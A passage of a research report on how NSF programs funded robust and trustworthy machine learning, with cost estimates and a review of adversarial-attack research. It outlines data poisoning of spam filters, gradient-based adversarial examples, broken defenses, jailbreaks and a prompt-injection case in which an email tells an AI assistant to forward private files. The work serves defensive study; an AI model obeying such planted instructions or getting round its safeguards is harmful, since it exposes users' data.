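- **Wide:** any research on robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), privacy or fairness. A sample abstract would propose to find out which features of a résumé lead a hiring program to rank it highly. That is useful to know, but the project need not make the program any more dependable.

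The broader definitions mostly include the narrower ones, so the count grows as the definition widens, and it can grow enormously. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a Georgetown University group that tracks new technology, counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, or 5,000 a year, on subjects including data poisoning, gender bias and explainable machine learning. A review cited in the 2020 essay found only about 50 papers' worth of work in 2019 from people close to effective altruism. The annual counts differ by a factor of about 100. Much of that gap surely comes from the definition, but the counts also differ in method and in whose work they include. Even the larger count was tiny next to AI research as a whole, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that this was still true after a big increase in 2023.

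The narrow and middle definitions depend on a project's aim, which abstracts don't always reveal. SaTC applicants had little reason to mention advanced AI, even if they hoped their work would contribute to its safety. The wide definition classifies projects by topic, which makes it easier to apply, but it includes projects that have almost nothing to do with the failures in the 2016 agenda.

Neither agenda fits neatly into one definition. Hendrycks and colleagues define safety research as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks." That emphasis is close to the narrow definition, but their list includes software that patches insecure code. Someone who cites this list to defend the relabeling view is therefore probably using the middle or wide definition. Buck's objection assumes the narrow one, so both could be right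 about the same grant.

### What divides the views

The amount of money is the easiest point to check once the definition is fixed. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that roughly 10 to 15 percent of CISE's AI funding went to the wide group of subjects in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. A large total would support the relabeling view, but a supporter of the security view could accept that total because they only doubt the work's value. Their view would be harder to defend if many of the abstracts met the narrow definition.

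Whether results carry over to current models matters more. The language models that worry safety researchers today are far larger than the digit classifiers in early experiments, and their users type words instead of supplying images. Attackers still look for inputs that make these models misbehave, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Open Philanthropy (2025) listed jailbreaks among its favorite topics in a call for technical safety research. The problem remains, but the earlier solutions may not work on current models. A method that limits changes to pixels could be useless against a cleverly worded request, though researchers can still test their defenses by attacking them. If that practice carried over but the methods did not, it would favor the workforce view.

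The last question is whether a separate call, SLES, changed what NSF funded. If SLES funded the same kinds of teams and projects as SaTC, CPS and FMitF, that would suggest either that the older programs already covered the subject or that the new one failed to attract different work. New projects on deception or badly chosen goals would suggest that the older programs had left a gap. Titles and abstracts could mislead, because a researcher can describe an old project in the language of a new call. Comparing the projects' methods and checking whether the investigators had worked on the same problem before would give better evidence.

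## What the award records show about amounts

Nobody appears to have published a total for what SaTC, CPS and FMitF spent on robust machine learning. The closest figure is the Federation of American Scientists' estimate that 10 to 15 percent of CISE's AI funding went to robustness, interpretability, privacy and fairness. That estimate comes from a fairly small sample and covers a different set of grants than the three programs' own, so it would need adjusting before anyone could infer much about them from it.

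### How the Federation made its estimate

The Federation searched NSF's public award database for CISE grants from fiscal years 2018 to 2022, using keywords such as "machine learning," "computer vision" and "reinforcement learning." The search found about 1,000 grants a year. The Federation made the search deliberately broad to miss as few AI grants as possible, and many of the results had little to do with AI.

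The Federation then picked 100 grants at random from each year. Its researchers read all 500 titles and abstracts and gave each grant a main research direction. Four directions made up what it called trustworthy AI. The others were "capabilities" (projects that make AI better at some task), "application" (projects that use existing methods in another field, such as climatology), and "other" (grants that were not about AI). Some grants also received a second or third direction.

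| Aim of the project | Share of CISE's AI funding |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | about 6% |
| Interpretability | about 2% |
| Fairness | about 2% |
| Privacy | under 1% in 2018, about 5 or 6% in 2022 |
| All four, main aim only | 10–15% a year |
| All four, including second and third aims | about 18% over the five years |

The 18 percent figure includes a grant's full amount even if trustworthy AI was a side interest. For example, a project to build a more accurate model that also happens to be easier to interpret would count in full.

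The Federation's privacy figures conflict on where the increase ended. Its summary gives a rise from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent, while its findings give a rise from under 1 percent to over 6 percent. The Federation dates the increase to around fiscal year 2020 and could not identify a cause.

The Federation saw no trend in the total, although the growth in privacy research would have raised it from about 10 percent to about 15 percent if the other three subjects had stayed near their averages. Those subjects must have varied enough to obscure the increase, as one would expect in a small sample.

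### Sampling error

The usual 95 percent margin of error for a share is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share and n is the number of awards in the sample. The Federation's write-up does not give the number of AI grants among each year's 100, although it links to a list showing how it sorted them. If there were 60, the margin for a share of 6 percent would be 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/60), or about 6 percentage points. The true figure for a single year could then be anywhere from almost nothing to 12 percent.

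Six percent of 60 is only three or four awards, so one more robustness project would raise the result by nearly 2 points. The formula is also crude for numbers this small. For a sample of 60 with four robustness awards, an exact calculation gives a range of about 2 to 16 percent.

Pooling the five years gives 300 AI awards and reduces the margin of error to about 2.7 percentage points, for a range of 3.3 to 8.7 percent. The five-year average is therefore much more reliable than the result for any one year.

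This weakens the finding that funding showed no trend. If trustworthy AI's true share of the money were 12 percent every year, estimates from samples of 60 would typically be off by about 4 points, so results of 8 percent one year and 16 percent the next would not be unusual. The samples are consistent with a constant share, but they would also be consistent with a real increase from 10 to 14 percent. The Federation claimed only that there had been no dramatic shift, which is about as much as the data can support. Federal AI strategies put more emphasis on trustworthy AI over this period, but these samples can't show whether its share of funding also rose.

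Even the rise in privacy research could be partly luck. Suppose the 2018 sample had no privacy projects and the 2022 sample had four. If nothing had changed between those years, all four would still fall in the same year about 12 percent of the time. Comparing only the first and last years therefore gives weak evidence of a rise, though the years in between might strengthen the case.

The Federation did not expect a sample two or three times as large to change the proportions much. That is probably right for the five-year average, but for a single year, doubling the sample to 120 AI awards would still leave a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

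### What one large award can do

These margins treat all awards as equal, but the Federation measured shares of money. Large awards make such shares less certain.

In a hypothetical sample of 60 AI awards worth $500,000 each, four awards for robustness would total $2 million out of $30 million, or 6.7 percent. Replacing one of the other 56 with a $10 million center would raise robustness's share to 30 percent if the center worked on robustness, or lower it to 5 percent if it didn't.

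One way to measure the loss of precision is the effective sample size:

effective n = (sum of the award amounts)² / (sum of the squared award amounts)

A sample of 59 awards of $500,000 and one of $10 million is about as informative as 14 equal awards, so the margin of error for a 6 percent share grows from 6 points to roughly 13. The pooled margin of 2.7 points would also grow, by an amount that depends on how many large awards the five samples contain.

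SaTC awarded about $10 million to the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. That was about 33 times the average award for the other projects NSF announced with it in 2018, which was about $304,000.

The effect of a Frontier award on the Federation's figures depends partly on whether the center's universities shared one grant or received separate ones. A sample of one grant in ten would probably miss a center with a single record. If each of the center's six universities received its own grant, the sample would have a 47 percent chance of including at least one of the six, and each grant included would shift the result by less.

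The effect is smaller in a complete count. If CISE made 600 AI awards of $500,000 each in a year and 6 percent were for robustness, an extra $10 million for a robustness center would raise robustness research's share of the money to 9 percent.

### Awards the estimate mixes together or leaves out

The Federation sorted grants by subject, not by program. Its 6 percent for robustness includes money from every CISE program, including SaTC, FMitF, Robust Intelligence and CISE's part of CPS. The figure therefore indicates the priority CISE gave the subject, but not which programs funded it.

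A search limited to CISE, NSF's computing directorate, also leaves out grants made by the engineering directorate. This omission matters most for cyber-physical systems (CPS). In the 2021 CPS call, NSF listed two engineering divisions as sponsors, one for civil, mechanical and manufacturing research and one for electrical and communications research. If one of them funded a project on safe steering with a neural network, the search would miss it.

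The gap could be large. According to NSF's *Administration Priorities and Crosscutting Research Topics Summary*, the engineering directorate spent $85.86 million on AI in fiscal year 2021, a quarter of what CISE spent. Nobody has estimated how much of that went to safety or robustness, and the share may well be higher among control engineers than among computer scientists.

### Turning the shares into dollars

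The Federation compared the money for dedicated programs with NSF's total AI research funding, which it put at nearly $800 million a year. The 6 percent figure applies only to CISE, so multiplying it by that total would not show how much NSF spent on robustness.

NSF reported spending $701.78 million on AI in fiscal year 2021. CISE accounted for $344 million, slightly less than half. The directorate for mathematical and physical sciences spent $110.63 million, and the one for technology, innovation and partnerships spent $86.79 million. Much of the work outside CISE probably used AI to study something else, such as new materials, so there is no reason to expect that the same share of it went to robustness as in CISE.

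The one-year amounts below come from applying the Federation's shares to CISE's $344 million. They use the three definitions given with the competing views.

| Definition | Closest category in the Federation's study | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | none | unknown | unknown |
| Middle | robustness and safety | about 6% | about $21 million |
| Wide | all four, main aim only | 10–15% | $34–52 million |
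| Wide, with side aims | all four, any aim | about 18% | about $62 million |

With the pooled margin of 2.7 points, the middle figure ranges from about $11 million to $30 million, and large awards widen that range further. The base is also mismatched, because the Federation identified AI grants by reading abstracts, while NSF's directorates report AI spending in their own way, and the two methods may not identify the same grants.

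The Federation's robustness category fits the middle definition well because it includes both adversarial inputs and distribution shift. It also includes research on how systems can fail. Some of that research might meet the narrow definition, but the Federation did not count it separately.

On these figures, CISE spent about $20 million on robustness in one year, roughly what NSF announced for SLES. If CISE's AI budget had been the same in all five years, which is unlikely, its robustness spending would total around $100 million. SLES was therefore a noticeable addition, but small compared with what CISE had already spent. The comparison could be very different for research on severe failures of advanced AI, because earlier spending on it is unknown and may have been tiny.

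### What the program budgets rule out

Each program's published budget is a loose upper limit on its spending on robust machine learning. In the table, the SaTC figure is actual spending, excluding the education directorate, and the other two are planned amounts.

| Program | Year | Amount for all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SaTC | fiscal year 2021 | $79.3 million |
| CPS | 2021 call | $32.4 million |
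| FMitF | 2018 and 2022 calls | $10 million |
| Total | | about $122 million |

SaTC's full budget for 2021 was larger, at $139.31 million, according to NSF. But $59.99 million came from the education directorate, whose share includes scholarships for students who go on to cybersecurity jobs in government. The directorate's money probably paid for little research on attacks against models.

SaTC's research funding hardly grew while machine learning was being added to its calls for proposals. CISE contributed $70.56 million in fiscal year 2015 and $70.81 million in fiscal year 2021, which is a cut after inflation. The engineering and social science contributions were the same in both years. Nearly all the growth came from education, which rose by a third. If SaTC did spend more on robust machine learning, the money therefore probably came from other security research, which would be some evidence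 that reviewers and program officers valued the subject.

The CPS budget was similarly flat. In an early call, NSF planned to spend about $32 million per competition on 20 to 32 awards. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NSF offers $32M for agency-specific research on cyber-physical systems* (2021) reported nearly the same sum for 20 to 30 projects, and US Ignite's *Cyber-Physical Systems*, a summary of the 2021 call, gave the figure as $32.4 million. A single CPS Frontier award of $7 million could use more than a fifth of that.

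FMitF's spending is the easiest to bound. In both 2018 and 2022, NSF planned for 12 research awards and 10 smaller ones, worth at most $9 million and $1 million in total, respectively. An equal split of the research money among the five original "fields" would have given machine learning $1.8 million a year, but NSF set no such quota. Even after NSF later raised the program's yearly budget to $10.5 million, FMitF could not have accounted for much of the CISE total.

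The Federation's estimate gives a tighter but less certain upper limit. If CISE spent between $11 million and $30 million a year on robustness across all its programs, the CISE portions of SaTC, CPS and FMitF together cannot have spent more than $30 million. The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning alone averaged $2 million a year, so the combined CISE amount was probably between $2 million and $30 million a year under the middle definition. That range is wide, but even its upper end is well below half of the programs' $122 million.

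Adding these budget lines to NSF's AI total could count some grants twice. NSF warns that its SaTC figures may overlap with other topics, and a SaTC grant on adversarial examples could appear under both cybersecurity and AI.

### How to count by program

A proper count would start with program codes instead of keywords. NSF's award records list "program elements," which identify the programs behind a grant, and "program references," which are closer to subject tags. Codes are safer to search than program names, which can be cut off. TREA's *FMitF*, a copy of one such record on a website that republishes NSF data, ends the program name at "Formal Methods in the F," so a search for the full name in that field would miss it.

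That record also lists both FMitF and Software and Hardware Foundations as program elements, so someone totaling awards by program could mistakenly count the same money in both. The grant went to the research institute SRI International in 2019 and paid for a training "bootcamp," so it belongs in FMitF's total but not in a count of research projects.

The next step is to find the relevant grants within each program, and keywords are a poor way to do this. CPS-VO, a website for NSF-funded researchers, lists 341 mostly SaTC projects in its *Project Highlight Slides*. Searching that list for "adversarial" would find a project on spying on computer networks before an attack, which has no obvious connection to attacks on models. It would miss "Trustworthy Machine Learning from Untrusted Models," at least by title. The Federation's search terms did not include "neural network" or "deep learning,"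 so they match nothing in the title of a project on "Bit Flip Attacks in Deep Neural Networks," though its abstract may have contained one of the search terms.

Reading every abstract would be better. At the 2018 rate of more than 225 new SaTC projects a year, plus about 60 from CPS and FMitF, five years would yield roughly 1,400 projects. At five minutes each, the abstracts would take a little under 120 hours to read.

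Anyone counting these grants should merge the linked records of joint projects before reading them. The bit flip project has two award numbers, and a project on security for smart home devices has four. NSF also pays some grants in installments, so the person counting should use either the money paid so far or the full planned amount throughout.

Two people should then sort the projects independently and compare their answers, because small errors matter a great deal when the subject is rare. If the true share is 6 percent and a reader wrongly accepts 2 of every 100 unrelated projects, the measured share rises to nearly 8 percent. The Federation described many of its own decisions as judgment calls and did not report how often different readers agreed.

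The count should give a total under each definition, in both projects and dollars, with Frontier awards shown separately. Readers could then see whether a high total came from many teams or from one center. A project would count under the narrow definition only if its abstract included some sign that the team was thinking about severe failures of advanced AI. A project on adversarial examples in malware detection would count only toward the wide total and perhaps the middle one.

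Some grants will still be hard to classify. The NSF-funded Center for Distributed Confidential Computing uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it. One planned use is training machine learning models on private data. Someone counting grants could reasonably classify the center as hardware security or as privacy-preserving machine learning. Because it is a multi-university center, that choice could change a year's total under the wide definition.

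### A partial count and newer figures

Based on their titles, about 13 of the 341 projects on the CPS-VO list are clearly about attacks on learned models or defenses against them, including the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning and projects on hidden functions in neural networks and on language models that spread propaganda. Another 8 or so could qualify, such as one on spam filters whose opponents keep adapting. The share is therefore about 4 percent of projects, or about 6 percent if the possible ones are included.

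Many more of the projects use machine learning as a tool, for instance to detect GPS spoofing or disloyal employees. Counting every title that mentions learning or AI would greatly exaggerate the amount of work on robustness.

The CPS-VO list has no dollar amounts, and it covers projects with highlight slides, not a random sample. It probably dates from around 2022, judging by its newest award numbers. Wang's 2023 slides, *National Science Foundation SaTC program*, report more than 1,000 active SaTC awards. If 4 to 6 percent of them were about robust machine learning, that would be about 40 to 60 awards. This is only an order-of-magnitude guess, because Wang counted awards and the CPS-VO list groups some of them into projects.

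*Secure and trustworthy cyberspace* (Li and Chen, 2024) seems to be the newest published study of the program. Li and Chen analyzed the records of 1,025 SaTC projects from 2015 to May 2023, partly by computer and partly by hand, and believed they were the first to do so. They listed adversarial attacks among the projects' key concepts, along with cryptography, cloud computing and differential privacy (a way to publish statistics without revealing much about any one person). But "adversarial attacks" is ambiguous in a security program, and a common concept could still account for little of the money.

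About 61 percent of the projects studied proposed to produce educational materials for schoolchildren, college students or the public, which bears on the workforce view. If the machine learning projects were typical, many would have taught people outside the research team as well as inside it, although the materials may have been about ordinary cybersecurity.

Li and Chen's total is also far below the nearly 3,000 projects that NSF reported for SaTC's first decade. Differences in the years covered, search methods and treatment of linked awards could all contribute to the gap.

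Newer figures cover AI spending as a whole but don't separate out robustness. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of its budget request for fiscal year 2026, lists $635.65 million in planned AI spending for 2024, including $342.18 million from CISE. The request for 2026 is slightly higher in total, at $655.23 million, but CISE's part falls 17 percent from the 2024 plan to $284.54 million. NSF's fact sheet *Expanding the Frontiers of AI* gives a rounded $750 million a year. Applying the Federation's 6 percent to any of these figures, even those for CISE alone, would assume that CISE's priorities have not changed since 2022, which is doubtful after the arrival of chatbots and a dedicated call for safety research.

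## Research on adversarial attacks and defenses

The earliest results came from security researchers who studied spam filters, virus scanners and network monitors in the 2000s. Attackers were already trying to evade these systems. A spammer, for example, could see which messages got through and adjust the next batch.

### Spam filters and poisoned data

One early target was the anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything unusual. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* cites a 2006 study of such detectors, by Marco Barreno and others, as early research on data poisoning. The detector in that study draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its past data, accepts anything inside, and retrains on what it accepted.

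An attacker who wants the detector to accept an intrusion can repeatedly submit harmless data just inside the edge of the sphere, on the side nearest the intrusion. Each submission moves the average, and therefore the sphere, slightly toward the intrusion, until the intrusion falls inside the sphere.

Barreno and the others worked out how much data this takes, building on Blaine Nelson's 2005 master's thesis about virus detection. If the detector starts with N normal data points, and the attacker needs to move the sphere by D times its radius, then the number of attack points M must satisfy:

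M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

With 1,000 normal points, moving the sphere by one radius takes at least about 1,700 attack points, and moving it by three radii takes about 19,000. The formula assumes the worst case for the defender, in which the attacker knows the algorithm and supplies all the new data. It is an early robustness guarantee, though for a far simpler model than a neural network.

The 2006 study acknowledges NSF and the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency but does not name a program or award. NSF's security program at the time was Cyber Trust, a forerunner of SaTC. It is a plausible source of the NSF funding, but NSF had other ways to fund security research.

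*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that poisoning also worked on software in everyday use. An attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless by sending spam filled with ordinary words. When users marked those messages as spam, the filter learned to associate those words with spam and started to block real mail. A more focused version of the attack could stop a victim from receiving one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

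*Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008) was Barreno's doctoral thesis at Berkeley. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues also classified attacks on learning systems and used the classification to plan both attacks on SpamBayes and possible defenses.

SaTC later funded research on repairing poisoned models. CPS-VO lists a Medium project, with Yinzhi Cao as an investigator, on "machine unlearning," which means removing the effect of particular training data without retraining the whole model. Someone who identified the poisoned 1 percent of a spam filter's training messages could use such a method to undo the damage.

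### The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning

In 2018, NSF funded the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning with a Frontier award, which Penn State reported as $9.98 million over five years. Patrick McDaniel, a computer scientist at Penn State, led the center with colleagues at Stanford, Berkeley, UC San Diego, Wisconsin and Virginia.

According to the abstract of the National Science Foundation's *End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems*, the center set out to understand the risks of machine learning and develop ways to manage them. It divided the research into three lines:

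- Defending a trained model against adversarial examples. This included measuring how strong a defense is and how much an attack costs.
- Finding training methods that still work when someone has tampered with the data.
- Studying the security of more advanced models, including how people might use generative models to make fake content, and how to stop someone from copying a model by sending it many queries.

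The last of these was forward-looking in 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

McDaniel said that the center wanted to develop "a new science of safe machine learning." He described the aim as making sure that nobody can exploit the technology to hurt its users. That description does not cover a model that does harm because its designers gave it the wrong goal, so the quote is weaker evidence for the relabeling view than it first appears.

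The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning reported more than 50 publications and 65 keynotes and distinguished lectures in its poster for a SaTC investigators' meeting, which CPS-VO posted in June 2022. It also listed two policy workshops on AI and cybersecurity, one with Germany's main research funder. The poster does not list the papers, so it cannot be used to judge their quality.

UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes work by team member Kamalika Chaudhuri and her colleagues on nearest-neighbor classifiers, which give a new image the label of the most similar images in the training data. The researchers found that some of these classifiers become more robust with more data. But the paper was already out when the university announced the grant, so the center almost certainly did not fund the work.

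NSF paid the universities separately. It lists Penn State's grant at $2,954,421, less than a third of the total. It lists Virginia's grant under the same title and for the same five years, from October 2018 to September 2023. The center's poster gives only Penn State's award number, so a search for that number alone would miss about $7 million.

HigherGov, a website that republishes government funding data, lists a $3,366,846 grant to Wisconsin for "Trustworthy Machine Learning," which began in October 2022 under NSF 17-576, the 2017 SaTC call. The grant's title closely matches the center's goals, so it is probably a continuation of the center's award. If it is, this is some evidence that the center answered the 2017 call, and some of its research had funding until September 2026, three years longer than planned. The grant could be new money or an unspent part of the original award, so adding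 it to the $9.98 million might count some dollars twice.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defense of the period is adversarial training, which means attacking the model while it is learning and training it on the results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

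Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's parameters. The loss L measures how badly the model does on an image. The attacker adds a change δ from a permitted set S, such as all changes of at most ε at each pixel. E is the average over all images.

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change to each image that maximizes the loss. The trainer then picks the θ that minimizes the average of these worst-case losses. If the final value is close to zero, permitted changes will almost never fool the model.

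Finding the worst change is usually too hard, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent. It starts from a random permitted change and calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel changed by more than ε, and repeats. The model then trains on the altered image.

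For CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the attack took seven steps per image. Each step changed pixels by 2 brightness levels out of 255, up to a total change of 8. Training with these steps takes about eight times as much computation as standard training.

Calculated changes to an image affect a classifier much more than random ones because their effects add up. Suppose a simple program for reading checks multiplies each of a scan's 784 pixels by 0.1 or −0.1, adds the results, and reads a 7 if the total is above zero. If a forger changes every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that pushes the total toward the wrong answer, the total moves by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 7.84. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by only about 0.28.

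The defense worked well on handwritten digits. An ordinary network classified 99.2 percent of them correctly, but only 6.4 percent after a simple one-step attack. With adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered digits was 98.8 percent, and the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried reduced it only to 89.3 percent.

Adversarial training worked much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, it lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2 to 87.3 percent, and accuracy under attack was just 45.8 percent. Mądry and colleagues called this "still far from satisfactory," and later models have done better.

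In the experiments, small networks trained against a strong attack gave every image the same label. Networks trained only against a large one-step attack resisted that attack but not the multi-step one.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that their attack came close to finding the worst permitted change. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that a model that resists this attack would resist any other attack that relies on gradients (the calculated effect of each pixel on the loss), but acknowledged that rare, much worse changes could exist.

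### Why so many defenses failed

Other teams soon claimed better results with methods that needed less computation, but most of these claims proved wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted at one major conference that claimed robustness to an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven of the methods relied on making the gradients useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

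Attackers use the gradient of a model's loss to find changes to an input that increase the loss. A defense can hide this information by making the loss change in flat steps, where the gradient is zero. The adversarial examples still exist, though, and an attacker can find them by using the gradient of a smooth approximation instead.

Thermometer encoding replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer, so that a tiny change in brightness usually had no effect. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to give 80 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues then attacked it using gradients calculated from a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30 percent, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

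The designers' own results had shown signs of a problem. Adversarial examples made for a different model had reduced accuracy to 67 percent, while the attack with full access reduced it only to 80 percent. Gilmer and colleagues warned about this pattern, called hardness inversion, in which an attacker with more information does worse.

Another defense resized and padded each image at random, so an attacker could not predict the model's exact input. Its designers considered an attack that covered many of the random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices, and the model's accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

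An independent team tried to break the two methods that did not hide gradients, both forms of adversarial training, and could not weaken the claims made for them. Under attack, the model from Mądry and colleagues still classified about 47 percent of the photographs correctly. The team's failure to break it is better evidence of its robustness than the original tests.

The main lesson was that designers should test a defense with an adaptive attack, which is created after the defense is finished and with full knowledge of how it works. A defense that stops every existing attack may fail against the first one aimed at it. Because one working attack is enough to break a defense, the defender has to show that no attack works.

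Reporting a model's accuracy separately for each attack can overstate its robustness. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and a second attack fools it on the other half, the model will have a reported accuracy of 50 percent against each. But a real attacker would use whichever attack works on a given image, so the true accuracy is zero.

Athalye and colleagues studied a small sample of nine papers from one conference, and they left out two others that came with proofs. Their results are still a good reason to distrust any robustness claim from that period that rests only on tests against existing attacks.

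### Randomized smoothing

A proof can end this cycle because it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. In 2019, exact proofs worked only for neural networks of moderate size. Randomized smoothing avoids this size limit by treating the network as a black box and adding noise to its inputs.

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a "smoothed" one. The smoothed classifier uses the original to label many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. Earlier researchers had proved that this gives some protection, at first using mathematics developed for privacy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the best guarantee possible from the share of copies that received each label alone.

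Suppose that the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ at each pixel. Let pA be the winning label's share of the vote and pB the runner-up's share. The attacker's change δ has length ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The function Φ(z) gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. In outline, the proof has four steps:

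1. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. Nothing is known about f except its votes on the original cloud, so the proof has to assume the worst f that fits those votes. For the winning label, that is an f with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, since the cloud then crosses the boundary as fast as possible.
3. In that worst case, the winner's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).
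4. The winner keeps its lead as long as the first number is larger than the second.

Solving for ‖δ‖ shows that the label can't change if the attacker's change is shorter than:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, this gives R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. If the vote were 99 percent to 1 percent, R would be about 1.16.

On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a guarantee with a radius of 0.64 would hold if the forger changed all 784 pixels of a scanned digit by about 0.023 each. It would also hold for a very faint pen mark that darkens 20 pixels by 0.1, a change of length about 0.45. It would not cover a mark that darkens the same pixels by 0.2, which has length 0.89, or a single white pixel turned black, which has length 1.

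In practice nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Their guarantee therefore had a failure probability of at most 0.1 percent. Certifying one image from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. Labeling an image without certifying it used 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

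| Radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certified accuracy counts an image only if the model labels it correctly and the guarantee reaches at least the stated radius. These figures come from 500 test images, so the 49 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points. They also show a tradeoff, since more noise gives a larger radius but hides details needed to label images correctly.

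At the time, smoothing was the only certified defense that had worked on full-resolution ImageNet. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that cover differently shaped sets of changes, and a series of negative results about the method.

### Who paid for the results

NSF's role varied among these papers, according to their acknowledgments. The table also lists *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), which describes an attack on defenses that hide gradients.

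| Paper | Funding named | NSF program named |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | NSF awards 1553428 and 1111109, Google and Sloan fellowships | none |
| Athalye and colleagues | NSF award CNS-1514457, Qualcomm, the Hewlett Foundation | none |
| *Stochastic Substitute Training* | NSF awards 1406192, 1652698 and 1700527 | SaTC, CAREER and SDI-CSCS |
| Cohen and colleagues | Bosch Center for AI | no NSF award |

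Only one of the four papers mentions SaTC. The CNS in the award to Athalye and colleagues stands for the Division of Computer and Network Systems, which also funded the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. SaTC may well have funded the Athalye paper too, but the division also runs other programs. As far as the acknowledgments show, industry funded the work on the guarantee for randomized smoothing, one of the most important results of the period.

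The SaTC award that supported *Stochastic Substitute Training* dates from around fiscal year 2014, judging by its number, long before the SaTC call mentioned attacks on machine learning. The original proposal may have been about something else, since a grant can support a student for years while the student's interests change. A count based on grant abstracts could miss papers like this one.

### What carries over to language models

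Adaptive testing applies to language models almost unchanged. If a company tests a jailbreak filter only on the known jailbreaks it was built to block, the result will look excellent but mean very little. A fair test lets attackers study the filter before writing new prompts, and it counts the filter as beaten on a request if any attempt gets through. Hardness inversion also remains a useful warning.

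Adversarial training partly carries over to language models. Developers can search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards and then train the model to refuse them. Mądry and colleagues could define the permitted changes to an input exactly and search them systematically, but nobody can list all the ways to phrase a harmful request, so a search may miss prompts that work.

Of this research, guarantees about small changes are the least useful for text, which has no real equivalent of a slightly darker pixel. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. A version of smoothing that deletes random words might guarantee that no change of three words affects a model's decision to refuse, but someone could still rewrite the whole request.

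Computing time is another obstacle. If a language model took one second to answer, 100,000 samples would take about 28 hours for a single prompt. The answers would also be hard to count as votes, because a model can word a refusal or a compliant answer in many ways.

The older results still have some direct value, because many current models accept images as well as text and an attacker can still alter the pixels. But most people use these models through text, and there the testing methods have remained much more useful than the defenses. This fits the workforce view better than the relabeling view.

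### Recent awards on language models and agents

SaTC has since begun funding work on language models. One SaTC Medium project, shared between universities, studies prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read. For example, a stranger might send an email that tells the recipient's AI assistant to forward private files. The project aims to prevent and detect such attacks and trace their origin, and the team plans to release its methods as open-source software.

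NSF's abstract attributes prompt injection to the lack of a clear boundary between instructions and data in a prompt. Security researchers have dealt with similar confusion in ordinary software for decades. The abstract for another NSF award, number 2450935, makes this comparison and proposes a systematic study of such attacks on AI applications. Prompt injection is a natural subject for a security program because it involves a clear attacker with a clear aim.

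Other awards are closer to AI safety in name, though they may not have come from SaTC. NSF award 2450546 funds an open framework for evaluating the safety of language models, including whether people can manipulate them into producing harmful content. Its abstract describes an arms race between threats and countermeasures. A fixed set of test prompts would quickly go out of date, so the framework will need adaptive attacks to stay useful.

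NSF also gave $250,000 for a National Academies workshop on research priorities for AI security. The abstract of NSF's *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* describes the subject as an "emerging discipline," nearly two decades after the Berkeley research on spam filters.

The newest of these awards is for teaching about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. McAdory (2026), in *National Science Foundation award supports proposed agentic artificial intelligence cybersecurity curriculum*, describes a planned four-part course. One part uses agents to defend computer systems, and another covers the security of the agents themselves. In the final project, students will build, protect and evaluate an agent.

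## Research on proving properties of neural networks

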